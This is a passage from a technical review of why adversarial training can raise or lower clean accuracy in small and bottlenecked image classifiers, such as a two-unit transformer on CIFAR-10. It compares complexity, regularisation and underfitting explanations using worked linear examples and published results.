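Adversarial training may reduce clean accuracy by less in a small model. Suppose a model can use only some of the weak inputs. With x₁ and all 10,000 weak inputs, the best possible clean accuracy is about 99.9%. With about 1,100 of the weak inputs it is 96%, and with 100 it is barely above 95%. Adversarial training yields 95% in each case, so the reduction shrinks from about five points to one and then to almost nothing, but it never becomes a gain. A narrow bottleneck need not have this effect, because a single unit can carry a weighted sum of all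 the inputs.

### Robust classifiers that are too complex for the model

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, argues that a classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist but be too complex for the network to represent.

In his simplest example, each of n inputs equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With 100,000 inputs, the sign of their sum matches the label almost every time, because the sum averages 2,000 on the correct side of zero with a standard deviation of about 316. An attacker who may change each input by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. Rounding each input to +1 or −1 before adding defeats this attack, but a linear classifier cannot do this because rounding is not linear.

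Linear classifiers that add up a chosen subset of the inputs become more accurate on clean data, but easier to attack, as they use more inputs. The one that does best under attack uses a single input and is right 51% of the time, even on clean data. Adversarial training within this class would therefore lower clean accuracy from almost 100% to 51%, although an accurate and robust classifier exists just outside the class.

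Another construction bears more directly on network size. One input feature reveals the label, but at a scale small enough for an attack to erase. The other features determine the label through a function that is hard to compute. Nakkiran notes that one could choose a function too hard for neural networks of a given size. A network of that size would then classify clean examples perfectly but do no better than chance under attack.

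If complexity is the main cause of the trade-off, adversarial training should reduce clean accuracy more in small models than in large ones, but at two and three units it raised clean accuracy. The small MNIST network that collapsed under PGD fits this explanation, and so does the greater loss in the smaller ImageNet model. The bottlenecked transformers do not fit it. Adversarial training reduced their clean accuracy less at five units than at ten, perhaps because only one of their layers is narrow.

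The explanation also works poorly for large networks. As Raghunathan and colleagues point out, the CIFAR-10 network that lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy fitted even the attacked training images perfectly, so its function class was rich enough.

### Robust training that needs more examples

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies a case where the model class contains a model that is both accurate and robust. Even then, training on extra, correctly labelled examples can increase the error on ordinary inputs when data are limited.

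In their three-dimensional example, a linear model has to learn three weights whose true values are (1, 0, 1). The training set has one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with the answer 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the fitting rule picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to (0.5, 0.5, 1). This moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1 but moves the second away from its true value of 0.

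Whether this correct extra example helps depends on the distribution of the new data. If the first two inputs are uncorrelated and have average squares λ₁ and λ₂, the example changes the expected squared error from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the error falls from 1 to 0.5, but with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 9, it rises from 1 to 2.5.

This explanation allows for a gain because it doesn't assume unlimited data. But the mathematics applies only to models with more weights than their data can determine. Once the examples determine every weight, the error in this noiseless setting is zero with or without extra examples. Any loss of clean accuracy should therefore shrink as models get smaller relative to their data, and so should any gain of this kind. A two-unit bottleneck hardly changes the number of weights relative to the data, since about 21 million weights remain in front of it.

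Experiments with unlabelled pictures support the view that a shortage of data is part of the problem. Raghunathan and colleagues used a standard-trained network to label 500,000 extra pictures, then trained a second network adversarially with them. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%. Standard training with the same extra pictures reached 96.4%, so the gap between standard and adversarial training shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews later theoretical work that supports both the need for more labelled data and Nakkiran's concern about complexity.

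### The shape of the boundary between classes

Two mathematical papers from late 2026 examine how far an attack moves the boundary between two classes when the model can draw any boundary. One of them, *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026), compares the best classifier under attack with the best classifier on clean data. With unlimited data and an attack budget of ε, the two boundaries lie within a distance of order ε of each other if the clean boundary is smooth, and of order √ε if it has corners. Both labels are almost equally likely close to the boundary, so a small shift reduces accuracy only slightly. Under the paper's assumptions, the extra clean error for a smooth boundary is of order ε², so halving the budget cuts it to about a quarter.

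For a fixed, well-behaved set of data, a flexible model loses almost no clean accuracy once the budget is small enough, which limits the conflict between robustness and accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues describe. Morris and colleagues present that earlier result as one about linear classifiers, but its bound holds for any classifier. The two results are compatible because the budget in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task is twice the shift in each weak input, so it is never small relative to the data.

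Their guarantee for limited data is of little practical use for images. For boundaries with corners, the required number of examples grows roughly as (1/ε)^(1.5d), where d is the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 2/255, that number has about 9,700 digits, even before constants.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) show in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* that robustness can require a simpler boundary. Suppose that, along one input, the likelier label changes from cat to dog and then back to cat after a stretch of width h. In a typical case, ignoring the stretch and labelling it cat adds about h² to the clean error. Keeping it adds about ε to the error under attack, because an attacker can push inputs within ε of its edges across them. With ε = 0.01, and constants aside, it is better to ignore a stretch of width 0.05 (0.0025 against 0.01) but keep one of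 width 0.3 (0.09 against 0.01). The best classifier under attack therefore has fewer small regions than the best clean one.

This can put the two goals in conflict even for the best possible learning method. In one of the paper's examples, a method that is as accurate as possible on clean data has a larger excess error under attack than necessary, by a factor that grows as n^(1/24), where n is the number of training examples. At 50,000 examples that factor is about 1.6, ignoring constants, so the conflict is mild.

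If the fine detail that robustness removes is also the first thing a small network fails to learn, adversarial training should reduce clean accuracy less in smaller networks. That would match the smaller drop at five units than at ten, although nobody has examined the decision boundaries of those networks. But with unlimited data and exact minimisation of the error rate, adversarial training could at best match standard training, so the gains at two and three units still require limited data, a training loss that differs from the error rate, or unfinished optimisation.

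## The regularisation explanation: fewer errors from too little data

According to the regularisation explanation, adversarial training helps a network that has too little data generalise better to new images. Goodfellow and colleagues explained their small MNIST gain this way, and Second Look Research suggested the same for the two-unit transformer. For linear models the mathematics is exact, so one can calculate the strength of the effect and which examples it acts on.

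### A penalty that fades as the fit improves

Take a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x, for labels y = ±1. Its margin, y w·x, is positive when the prediction is right. An attacker may add to each input x_j any amount δ_j between −ε and ε, which changes the margin to

$$y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x+\sum_j y\,w_j\delta_j$$

Each term of the sum depends on a single δ_j, so the attacker can minimise the terms one at a time. The lowest value of y w_j δ_j is −ε|w_j|, at δ_j = −ε y sign(w_j). Adding these up gives −ε‖w‖₁. For any loss ℓ that falls as the margin grows,

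$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=\ell\big(y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)$$

Adversarial training of a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ budget ε is standard training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this result for any convex loss and any norm. Under an ℓ2 budget, the ordinary length of w replaces ‖w‖₁.

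Weight decay, the most common regulariser, also penalises large weights. Its ℓ1 form adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss, so the penalty is the same for every example, however well the model classifies it. Adversarial training applies the penalty inside the loss function, so the added loss depends on the example's margin. The table compares the two for the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), when ε‖w‖₁ = 1 and λ = ε.

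| Margin on the clean example | Clean loss | Loss under attack | Added by the attack | Added by weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong) | 2.13 | 3.05 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 5 (confidently right) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |

The penalty almost disappears on the confidently correct example and stays near its full size on the wrong one. Making all the weights larger doesn't help with the wrong one, because its margin and ε‖w‖₁ grow in the same proportion. If every training example has a margin above ε‖w‖₁, larger weights drive the attacked loss towards zero and the penalty disappears. In a model that underfits, many examples have smaller margins, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues warn about the underfitting regime.

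They considered ℓ1 weight decay harsher than adversarial training because its penalty remains even when the margins are good. With several classes it is harsher still, since it treats each class score as if an attacker could damage it separately, while a single perturbation rarely lines up with the weights of every class. A coefficient of 0.0025 stalled their MNIST network, though it was only a hundredth of the attack budget with which such networks trained well, and smaller coefficients gave no regularisation benefit.

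Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, preferred weight decay to adversarial training. They describe adversarial training as shifting the data relative to the loss and weight decay as scaling the loss. They argue that adversarial training is unstable at large budgets because the shift is the same size however far an example lies from the boundary. They tested a logistic regression that classifies handwritten 3s and 7s. With ℓ2 weight decay, its error under FGSM at a budget of 0.25 was 59%, against 99% for the model of Goodfellow and colleagues, but its clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%. A model with fewer than 800 weights and about 12,000 training images has little overfitting to correct, so the extra regularisation mostly reduced its clean accuracy.

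The same penalty appears in networks, as an approximation. Within a small enough ball, a network's loss is close to linear in the picture, which gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

FGSM is the attack that reaches this maximum. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_k\big(p_k-\mathbb 1[k=y]\big)\nabla_x f_k$$

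where f_k is the score of class k and p_k its probability. When the network gives the right label a probability near 1, every bracket is near zero and the penalty fades, as in the linear case.

The approximation gets worse as the budget grows, and it is incomplete even at small budgets. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on attacks that change smoothly with the weights, so that each update could account for how the attack would respond. These attacks had a much weaker regularising effect, which the researchers suggest may be because such examples are easier to resist.

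### Which fit adversarial training selects

Linear regression shows what this penalty does when a model can fit its training data perfectly, as large networks often can. Let r be the error on one training example, the difference between its true value and the prediction x·β, where β is the vector of weights. Under attack, Ribeiro and colleagues show, the squared error on this example becomes

$$\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2=r^2+2\varepsilon|r|\,\|\beta\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$$

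where ‖β‖_* is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ budget and the ordinary length for an ℓ2 budget. The middle term grows with the error, so badly fitted examples again push hardest towards small weights. The last term never fades, unlike anything in the classification case.

For an ℓ2 budget, differentiating half of this expression gives the same pull on the weights as ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared length of β) with coefficient ε² + ε|r|/‖β‖. With ε = 0.1 and ‖β‖ = 1, the coefficient is 0.02 when the error is 0.1 and 0.11 when the error is 1. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, proves a matching result for whole training runs on high-dimensional Gaussian data. There, adversarial least squares behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that both change during training.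 If training settles, it ends at the solution of a ridge regression with the final penalty.

If the model has more weights than training examples, many settings of β fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that below a threshold budget, adversarial training still fits every example exactly and selects the fit with the smallest norm. To see why, consider a single training example with an input of length 1 and a target of 1, and let the weights be α times the input. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the quantity to minimise is |1 − α| + ε|α|. For any ε below 1, the minimum is at α = 1, a perfect fit. For any ε above 1, it is at α = 0, and the model predicts 0 for every input. Ridge regression instead gives α = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as the penalty λ grows and fits perfectly only as λ approaches 0.

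With more data, there is a range of budgets between the two extremes where ℓ∞ adversarial training behaves much like the Lasso (least squares with ℓ1 weight decay). Above an upper threshold, all the weights are zero, which is the linear counterpart of the small MNIST network that gave every digit the same label. On a dataset of ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients, adversarial training and the Lasso gave almost the same coefficients over the whole range of penalties. On a wheat-genetics dataset with 1,000 inputs, both methods, each at its best setting, predicted new cases clearly better than the smallest-norm exact fit, but all three became similar as the number of inputs grew.

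A suitable budget also depends on the amount of data. Ribeiro and colleagues derive an error bound for a budget proportional to √(log p / n), where p is the number of inputs and n is the number of examples. This budget does not depend on how noisy the targets are. With four times the data, it is about half as large, so an attack that regularises well on a small training set can be too strong on a large one.

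### One strong feature against a hundred weak ones

A small calculation shows how such a gain can arise and how it can turn into a loss. A model has to predict a label y = ±1 but has room for only one of two sources of information. One is a strong feature, equal to ±1, that matches the label 80% of the time. The other is a group of 100 weak features, each normally distributed with mean 0.1y and variance 1. To use the weak group, the model weights each feature by the average of y times that feature over the n training examples, then predicts the sign of the weighted sum.

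Let n = 100. Each weight is then 0.1 plus a sampling error with a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the errors are about as large as the true values. On a new example, the weighted sum falls on the correct side of zero by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 on average. Its standard deviation is the length of the weight vector, √(100 × (0.01 + 0.01)) ≈ 1.41. The mean is therefore 0.71 standard deviations from zero, and since the sum is normally distributed, it has the right sign 76% of the time.

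The training examples look much easier because each one helped to set the weights, which tilts the sampling errors in its favour. The average rises to 100 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 2 and the standard deviation hardly changes, so the weak group scores about 92%. Since this is higher than 80%, standard training selects the weak group.

If an attacker can shift every input by up to 0.2, the strong feature drops from 1 to 0.8 at worst and keeps its sign, so it still scores 80%. The weak group's margin falls by 0.2 times the sum of its absolute weights. That sum is about 11.7 (above 10 because some weights have the wrong sign), so the average margin falls by 2.33, from 2 to −0.33, and training accuracy under attack falls to about 41%. Adversarial training therefore selects the strong feature, and test accuracy rises from 76% to 80%. Any attack budget from about 0.07 up to 1 has the same effect.

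More data makes the weights more accurate. With n training examples, the weak group's test accuracy is Φ(1/√(1 + 100/n)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Accuracy reaches 80% at about 243 examples.

| Training examples | Weak group, training | Weak group, training under attack | Weak group, test | Clean-accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99% | 74% | 67% | +13 points |
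| 100 | 92% | 41% | 76% | +4 points |
| 243 | 88% | 29% | 80% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 20% | 83% | −3 points |
| Unlimited | 84% | 16% | 84% | −4 points |

In the 100-example row, adversarial training raises the training error by 12 points and narrows the train-test gap by 16, so the whole gain comes from less overfitting. The gain also disappears with 20 examples or fewer, because the weak group then fits its training set so closely that it scores above 80% even under attack, and adversarial training ends up using it too.

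The example also depends on the model having room for only one source. After standard training with n = 100, a larger model that used both sources, weighting each by how reliable it looked in training, would score about 82% on new examples, which beats the strong feature alone. Adversarial training therefore helps the small model in this example but not the larger one. But a two-unit bottleneck need not force a model to choose between the sources, since even one unit can combine all 101 features.

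### Experiments with smaller training sets

Experiments with real images agree with this example in some cases and contradict it in others. In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues constructed an artificial problem that can produce both outcomes. The input x is almost always a whole number, and occasionally a whole number shifted slightly up or down. The target is m times the nearest whole number, plus random noise. The model is a flexible smooth curve with a penalty on its roughness. Standard training fits the points as given, while robust training fits each point at whichever of three positions gives the largest error: the whole number, or that number shifted up or down.

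With m = 1, the true function is a staircase. A straight line passes through it at every whole number, so with few examples standard training finds the line and does well on nearly all new inputs. Robust training has to make the curve flat around each whole number in the training set, which produces a jagged staircase that extrapolates badly to missing steps. At 40 examples, robust training has the higher test error. The difference shrinks as data are added, and by 25,000 examples robust training does better, because it has learned the flat steps, which appear in standard training only through rare shifted examples. Raghunathan and colleagues chose the best roughness penalty separately for each method and sample size, so poor tuning cannot explain the difference. Adding randomly shifted copies of the examples similarly raised test error on small training sets.

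When m = 0, the true function is flat and the robust answer is also the simplest one. Adversarial training gave the lower test error on this problem when the labels were noisy. When Raghunathan and colleagues removed the noise, the advantage disappeared because both methods found the flat line from a single example.

More data therefore had opposite effects in the two artificial problems. With more data, adversarial training went from raising clean accuracy to lowering it in the example of strong and weak features, while the reverse happened on the staircase. Scarce data favours adversarial training only if the robust solution is the simpler one to learn.

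MNIST seems to be a case of this kind. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small three-layer convolutional network on subsets of between 120 and 60,000 digits, with the usual perturbation budget of 0.3. Adversarial training gave lower clean test error than standard training, and the difference was largest on the smallest subsets and shrank as both methods approached the same low error. Every network classified all its clean training digits correctly, so the gain came entirely from a smaller gap between training and test error. A small network can therefore gain from adversarial training without being under-capacity.

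This contradicts Tsipras and colleagues, who had found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on the full MNIST training set. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the starting weights. In their account, the earlier adversarially trained network had not converged even after many epochs. When they switched to Xavier initialisation, which scales each layer's starting weights to the number of units it connects, adversarial training converged faster and reached the same robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Standard training gave the same result with either initialisation. The choice of initialisation was therefore enough to change the sign of the measured effect, which is only a fraction of a point on MNIST.

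On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training gave higher test error than standard training, and the gap was greatest on small subsets of the data. They trained a wide residual network on subsets from 1,250 images to the full 50,000, with ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255 to 4/255, a range that includes the 2/255 used by Second Look Research. Adversarial training did worse even though the networks fitted all their clean training images, so those trained on small subsets were overfitting badly and a regulariser had plenty to correct. It came out slightly ahead only with about 100 images, ten per class, where accuracies were too low to be useful.

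Goodfellow and colleagues got their 0.1-point gain on MNIST with a network of 240 units per layer. They then trained a version with 1,600 units per layer, which overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14% without adversarial training. With it, the error averaged 0.78% over five runs, a gain of 0.36 points. The comparison is not exact, because they also changed the rule for stopping training. Still, the wider network gained more, as one would expect if the benefit comes from reducing overfitting. If narrow networks benefited most, the 240-unit network should have gained more.

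### When the attack hits the useful feature

In the worked example, the attack made the features that caused overfitting useless but left the one that generalised usable. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, studied the reverse case. In their data, the first input equals +r/2 or −r/2 according to the label, and all the others are noise. The attacker may change only the first input, and by less than r/2, so a classifier that uses this input alone is always right, even under attack. They call this a directed attack because it changes only the useful signal.

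With fewer examples than inputs, a linear classifier can separate the training set perfectly by combining the signal with noise. Training under attack moves every example closer to the true boundary, so the signal appears less useful and the classifier leans more on the noise. Clarysse and colleagues prove that clean error and error under attack both rise steadily with the training budget. For noise of variance 1 and d inputs, their formula for the clean error is roughly

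$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(r/2)\,(r/2-\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{d/n}}\right)$$

With r = 12, d = 10,000 and 50 examples, standard training has a clean error of about 0.5%. A training budget of 4.5 raises it to about 26%. With 500 examples, the same budget gives an error of about 2%.

The damage is therefore worst when data are scarce, which is where adversarial training should help most if the regularisation explanation is right. Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with attacks that black out a 2 × 2 patch of the image. Adversarial training gave a higher error under attack than standard training on small subsets, although it helped on large ones. The result may not carry over to the bottlenecked transformer, because these attacks visibly remove information about the object and a change of 2/255 per colour value does not. But it rules out the general claim that adversarial training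 helps whenever a model has too little data.

### A smaller gap in loss can come with more mistakes

Researchers sometimes call adversarial training a regulariser because it shrinks the gap between training and test loss, but the gap in accuracy can change differently. Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, adversarially trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with increasing ℓ∞ budgets. As the budget grew, training loss rose and the gap between training and test loss shrank on all three datasets, as it would with any regulariser, but test error also rose. On the two CIFAR datasets, this happened even though test loss tended to fall.

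A network can have a lower average loss than another and still make more errors. Suppose one network classifies 95 of 100 pictures correctly, giving the right label a probability of 0.999 on each, and misclassifies the other five, giving the right label only 0.001. Its average loss is 0.35, nearly all of it from the five confident mistakes. A second network classifies 88 correctly, giving the right label 0.85, and misclassifies the other twelve, giving it 0.3. Its average loss is only 0.29, though it makes more than twice as many errors.

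Wen and colleagues found such a change in adversarially trained networks, where margins crowded around zero and more test images fell slightly on the wrong side of a boundary. They link this to each layer's weights, which came to amplify differences in all directions more evenly, including those that separate classes. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test error widened even though the gap in loss narrowed. The error gap also widened in the wide network that lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy. Crediting regularisation with a clean-accuracy gain therefore requires both training and test accuracy, because loss curves can look like successful regularisation while accuracy is falling.

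Overfitting can also be harmless, and then a regulariser has little to correct. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove this for a simplified transformer with one attention layer. In their data, one patch of each picture contains a signal of length ‖μ‖ that identifies the class, and the other patches are noise. Their result needs N × SNR² to exceed a constant, where N is the number of examples and SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, so halving the SNR requires four times as many examples. When this condition holds and the budget is small compared with ‖μ‖, adversarial training drives the training loss under attack close to zero, and the error on new pictures is also tiny.

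Their bound on the clean error does not contain the budget and agrees with earlier results for standard training, so it gives no reason to expect a gain. Larger budgets mostly do harm. At moderate budgets, the attack keeps the attention layer from learning which patch matters, so the transformer behaves like a linear model that needs a stronger signal and trains more slowly. Once the budget reaches ‖μ‖, no classifier can get its error under attack below 25%. Zhang and colleagues tested the condition with 2 to 22 artificial training examples, and the boundary between success and failure matched the theory.

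### What a narrow network would have to be doing

Regularisation can explain a gain in a narrow network only if the network overfits under standard training. It must classify its training pictures much better than new ones, and a good part of that gap must be avoidable. The two-unit transformer could meet this condition if the layers before its bottleneck memorised the training pictures. Its test accuracy is 54%, so the gap could be as large as 46 points.

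The explanation would also have to account for the difference between widths. At ten units, where adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, the gap between training and test accuracy after standard training can't be more than about 10 points. For regularisation to explain the 24-point gain at two units, the narrower layer would have to make the same backbone overfit far more, although narrowing a layer normally reduces overfitting. That could happen if the training pictures are easy to place on a circle one by one but hard to place by a rule that also works for new pictures. But the results on the CIFAR-10 subsets are evidence against the explanation, because those networks overfit heavily and adversarial training still lowered their clean accuracy, including at the same budget.

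This explanation is also not specific to adversarial attacks. If the two-unit transformer mainly needs regularisation, a well-tuned weight penalty or a shorter training run should recover a good part of the 24 points.

The regularisation explanation fails if the two-unit networks still misclassified a large share of their own training pictures after standard training. Most of the gain would then have to come from fitting those pictures better, which regularisation does not normally help with.

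## The underfitting explanation: unfinished optimisation and a mismatched loss

The underfitting explanation is that standard training leaves the two-unit transformer short of the best fit its architecture allows, and adversarial training brings it closer. If so, adversarial training should raise its clean accuracy on the training pictures as well as on new ones.

Either standard training stopped before reaching its lowest loss, or the weights with the lowest loss do not give the fewest errors. Comparing the two networks' average cross-entropy on clean training images distinguishes these cases. If the adversarially trained network has the lower loss, including any weight penalty for both networks, standard training did not minimise its own objective. If it has the higher loss but makes fewer errors on the same images, the loss is a poor guide to accuracy.

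### How a narrow layer can trap training

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. A ReLU is dead if its input is negative for every training picture. It then outputs zero for all of them, so its weights receive no gradient. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) defines a network as dead when its final layer is dead, which happens whenever any earlier layer dies.

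Narrow layers are more likely to switch off entirely because they have fewer units. With symmetric random starting weights, each ReLU in a layer is off for a given picture with probability 1/2, so all the units are off with probability 1/4 in a two-unit layer and 1/1,024 in a ten-unit layer. For ten-layer networks, *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) puts the chance of starting as a constant function at about 1% with ten units per layer, above 10% with five and above 60% with three. Training can adjust only the last layer of a network that starts this way. *Improved weight initialization for deep and narrow feedforward neural network* (2023) reports that better starting weights have not removed the problem.

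Dead layers can't explain the transformer's result, though. A dead network scores 10% on CIFAR-10, and the standard-trained networks all scored near 54%, so none of them was dead.

In a less drastic failure, the units would stay active but the final layer's directions for different classes would merge. If the cat and dog directions coincide, the network gives the same label to pictures of both and gets at least half of them wrong. On CIFAR-10, each merged pair lowers the maximum accuracy by 10 percentage points, so five merged pairs would limit accuracy to 50%.

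A 2026 replication of the toy experiments by Stevinson and colleagues found merging of this kind. The toy network receives a list of numbers, each of them evidence for one class, compresses the list into a few units and picks the class with the most evidence. As the replicators made certain pairs of inputs appear together more often, the directions of the paired inputs moved onto a shared axis when the layer was too narrow, and stayed nearly perpendicular when it was wide enough. Training could be getting stuck in the merged arrangement, or that arrangement could be the best one available to so narrow a layer.

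For the real transformers, Stevinson and colleagues measured how much the ten class directions overlap. With two units, the average absolute cosine between pairs of directions was 0.61. We can't tell from this figure whether classes merged. Ten directions spaced evenly around a circle give 0.608, but so do five evenly spaced directions with two classes on each, because the absolute value treats opposite directions as identical. Anyone could check by reading the angles from the final layer of the replicated transformers, whose weights are released.

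Another measurement counts against bad luck at initialisation as the explanation. In a plane, two classes can swap places only by passing through each other or through the centre, which would temporarily raise the loss, whereas with three units one class can go around the other. A two-unit network might therefore get stuck with the order of classes it started from. If so, networks trained from different random seeds should end with different orders, but the pattern of cosines was almost the same across seeds, with a correlation of 0.99. Whatever limits the two-unit transformer seems to affect every seed in the same way. Every seed could still get stuck in the same order if the data caused it, for instance because any network has trouble telling some classes apart early in training.

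Training can also end too soon. In the toy network with two units and six classes, Stevinson and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 31.0%, and the replicators measured 50.4%. The replicators attribute the difference to training for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. They also used a stronger attack, which should have lowered their figure, and with five units their networks scored lower than the originals. No run changed only the number of steps, so their explanation remains an inference.

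That result concerns robust accuracy. Clean accuracy had little room to improve, since the original toy networks already exceeded 95% and the replicated one reached 99.8% with six classes and two units. The comparison therefore only suggests that short training can distort results for narrow models. The transformers trained for far longer, roughly 105,000 updates over 300 epochs, but on a much harder task.

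### Whether attacked pictures would free a trapped network

Attacked images have a higher loss than clean ones, so they might keep the gradients large enough for training to continue. With the logistic loss, each example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its margin. For a confidently correct example with a margin of 5, an attack that lowers the margin by 1 raises this factor from 0.007 to 0.018, or 2.7 times. For a misclassified example with a margin of −2, the same attack raises it only from 0.88 to 0.95. The proportional increase is therefore largest on examples that the network already handles well, which is little help to a network that is stuck on the others.

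Experiments also suggest that attacks make optimisation harder. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate one reason with a single weight θ, an input of 1 and the loss log(1 + e^θ). Training should push θ down without limit. Under a budget of ε the loss becomes

$$\log\left(1+e^{\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|}\right)$$

The slope of the adversarial loss is (1 + ε)/2 just above θ = 0 and (1 − ε)/2 just below. Without an attack, both slopes are 0.5. With ε = 0.6 they are 0.8 and 0.2, so training slows to a quarter of its speed as θ crosses zero. With ε = 1.2 the slope below zero is −0.1, so training stops at θ = 0, where the model's output doesn't depend on its input. Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough attack budget has the same effect on any linear classifier.

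A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. Over the first 2,000 updates, larger perturbation budgets gave smaller gradients, and both the weights and the training error under attack changed more slowly. This makes it harder for a trapped network to escape. Over the last 2,000 updates, the gradient had almost vanished in standard training but not in adversarial training, where the weights were still bouncing around. Adversarial training also ended in sharper minima, where the loss rises steeply when the weights change. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) makes the same point about sharpness for a much simpler classifier.

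Adversarial training also tends to produce dead units, because a unit that always outputs zero passes on no perturbation. According to Liu and colleagues, whole layers usually die when the network is narrow and the perturbation budget is large. They therefore started with a budget of zero and raised it gradually. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, their two narrowest networks failed to train when the budget was constant but gave competitive results when it was raised gradually. Small networks therefore collapse under strong attacks partly because optimisation fails.

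A gradual schedule begins with almost unaltered images, so its success suggests that clean images help a narrow network leave its starting region better than attacked ones do. On CIFAR-10, the schedule also cut the clean error of a VGG network, an older convolutional design, from 28.3% to 23.6%, but it made almost no difference to a ResNet-18.

These difficulties grow with the budget, and the transformers were trained with a small one, so the harm to optimisation may have been slight. But the underfitting explanation requires adversarial training to help optimisation, and Liu and colleagues found no sign that it did at any budget.

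### When the lowest loss does not give the fewest errors

Even perfect optimisation can leave a small model with avoidable errors. Take a model with one weight w that predicts the sign of wx, for labels y = ±1. Suppose yx equals 1 in 70% of cases and −3 in the other 30%. Any positive weight classifies 70% of cases correctly, and any negative weight 30%. The average logistic loss is

$$L(w)=0.7\log(1+e^{-w})+0.3\log(1+e^{3w})$$

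At w = 0 the slope of the loss is 0.1, so the loss falls as w becomes negative. It is lowest at about w = −0.12, where the model is right only 30% of the time. The minority cases lie three times as far from zero, so a positive weight gets them badly wrong, and the logistic loss penalises large mistakes more than small ones. More data or longer training would not help.

An attacker who can shift x by ε lowers every margin by ε|w|. Starting from w = 0, the loss now changes at a rate of (ε − 0.2)/2 as the weight moves in the negative direction and (ε + 0.2)/2 as it moves in the positive direction. Once ε reaches 0.2, neither move lowers the loss, so adversarial training drives the weight to zero. The model can then only guess, and guessing at random would score 50% when the two labels are equally common, 20 points better than standard training. Adversarial training removes the bad solution but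 cannot find the good one at any ε, because in a one-weight model the attack can shrink the weight to zero but never reverse its sign.

Adversarial training can find a somewhat better rule if we add a second input that equals 10y in 52% of cases and −10y in the rest, independently of the first. Standard training uses both inputs, but the first outweighs the second in every case, so accuracy stays at 30%. At ε = 0.3, adversarial training sets the first weight to zero, because the average of yx for that input is 0.2 in size, less than ε. It keeps the second input, whose average is 0.4, and reaches 52% accuracy.

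This gain occurs with unlimited data and exact minimisation, so it comes entirely from the mismatch between loss and errors. It is also fragile. The best linear rule still scores 70%, and if the second input were ±1 instead of ±10, the attack would remove that input first.

The two-unit transformer has far more weights than these models, but its narrow layer also creates a mismatch. Suppose that the ten class directions have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle, and that every picture's activation has length 6 and points along the direction of its correct class. Every label is then correct, but the cross-entropy is still 0.51 because each neighbouring class scores 81% as high as the correct one. With ten units, the class directions can point away from one another, and activations of the same length give a loss of about 0.01. The two-unit network can lower its loss only by lengthening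 its activations or class directions, so a weight penalty that suits a wide network may be too strong for it.

The mismatch can also produce wrong labels. Suppose the layers before the bottleneck cannot tell apart a group of training pictures, of which 40% are cats, 30% ships and 30% frogs. The cat direction is at 0 degrees, and the ship and frog directions are at 144 and 216 degrees. Labelling the whole group "cat" would be right 40% of the time. But the weighted average of the three directions points to 180 degrees, and so does the activation with the lowest cross-entropy. The network therefore gives every picture the label of the class at 180 degrees, even though none of the pictures belongs to that class.

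Training also moves the class directions, which reduces this problem. Stevinson and colleagues found that classes with shared visual features, such as cat and dog, end up close together. Still, each class has only two neighbours on a circle, so a class that resembles three others can't be next to all of them.

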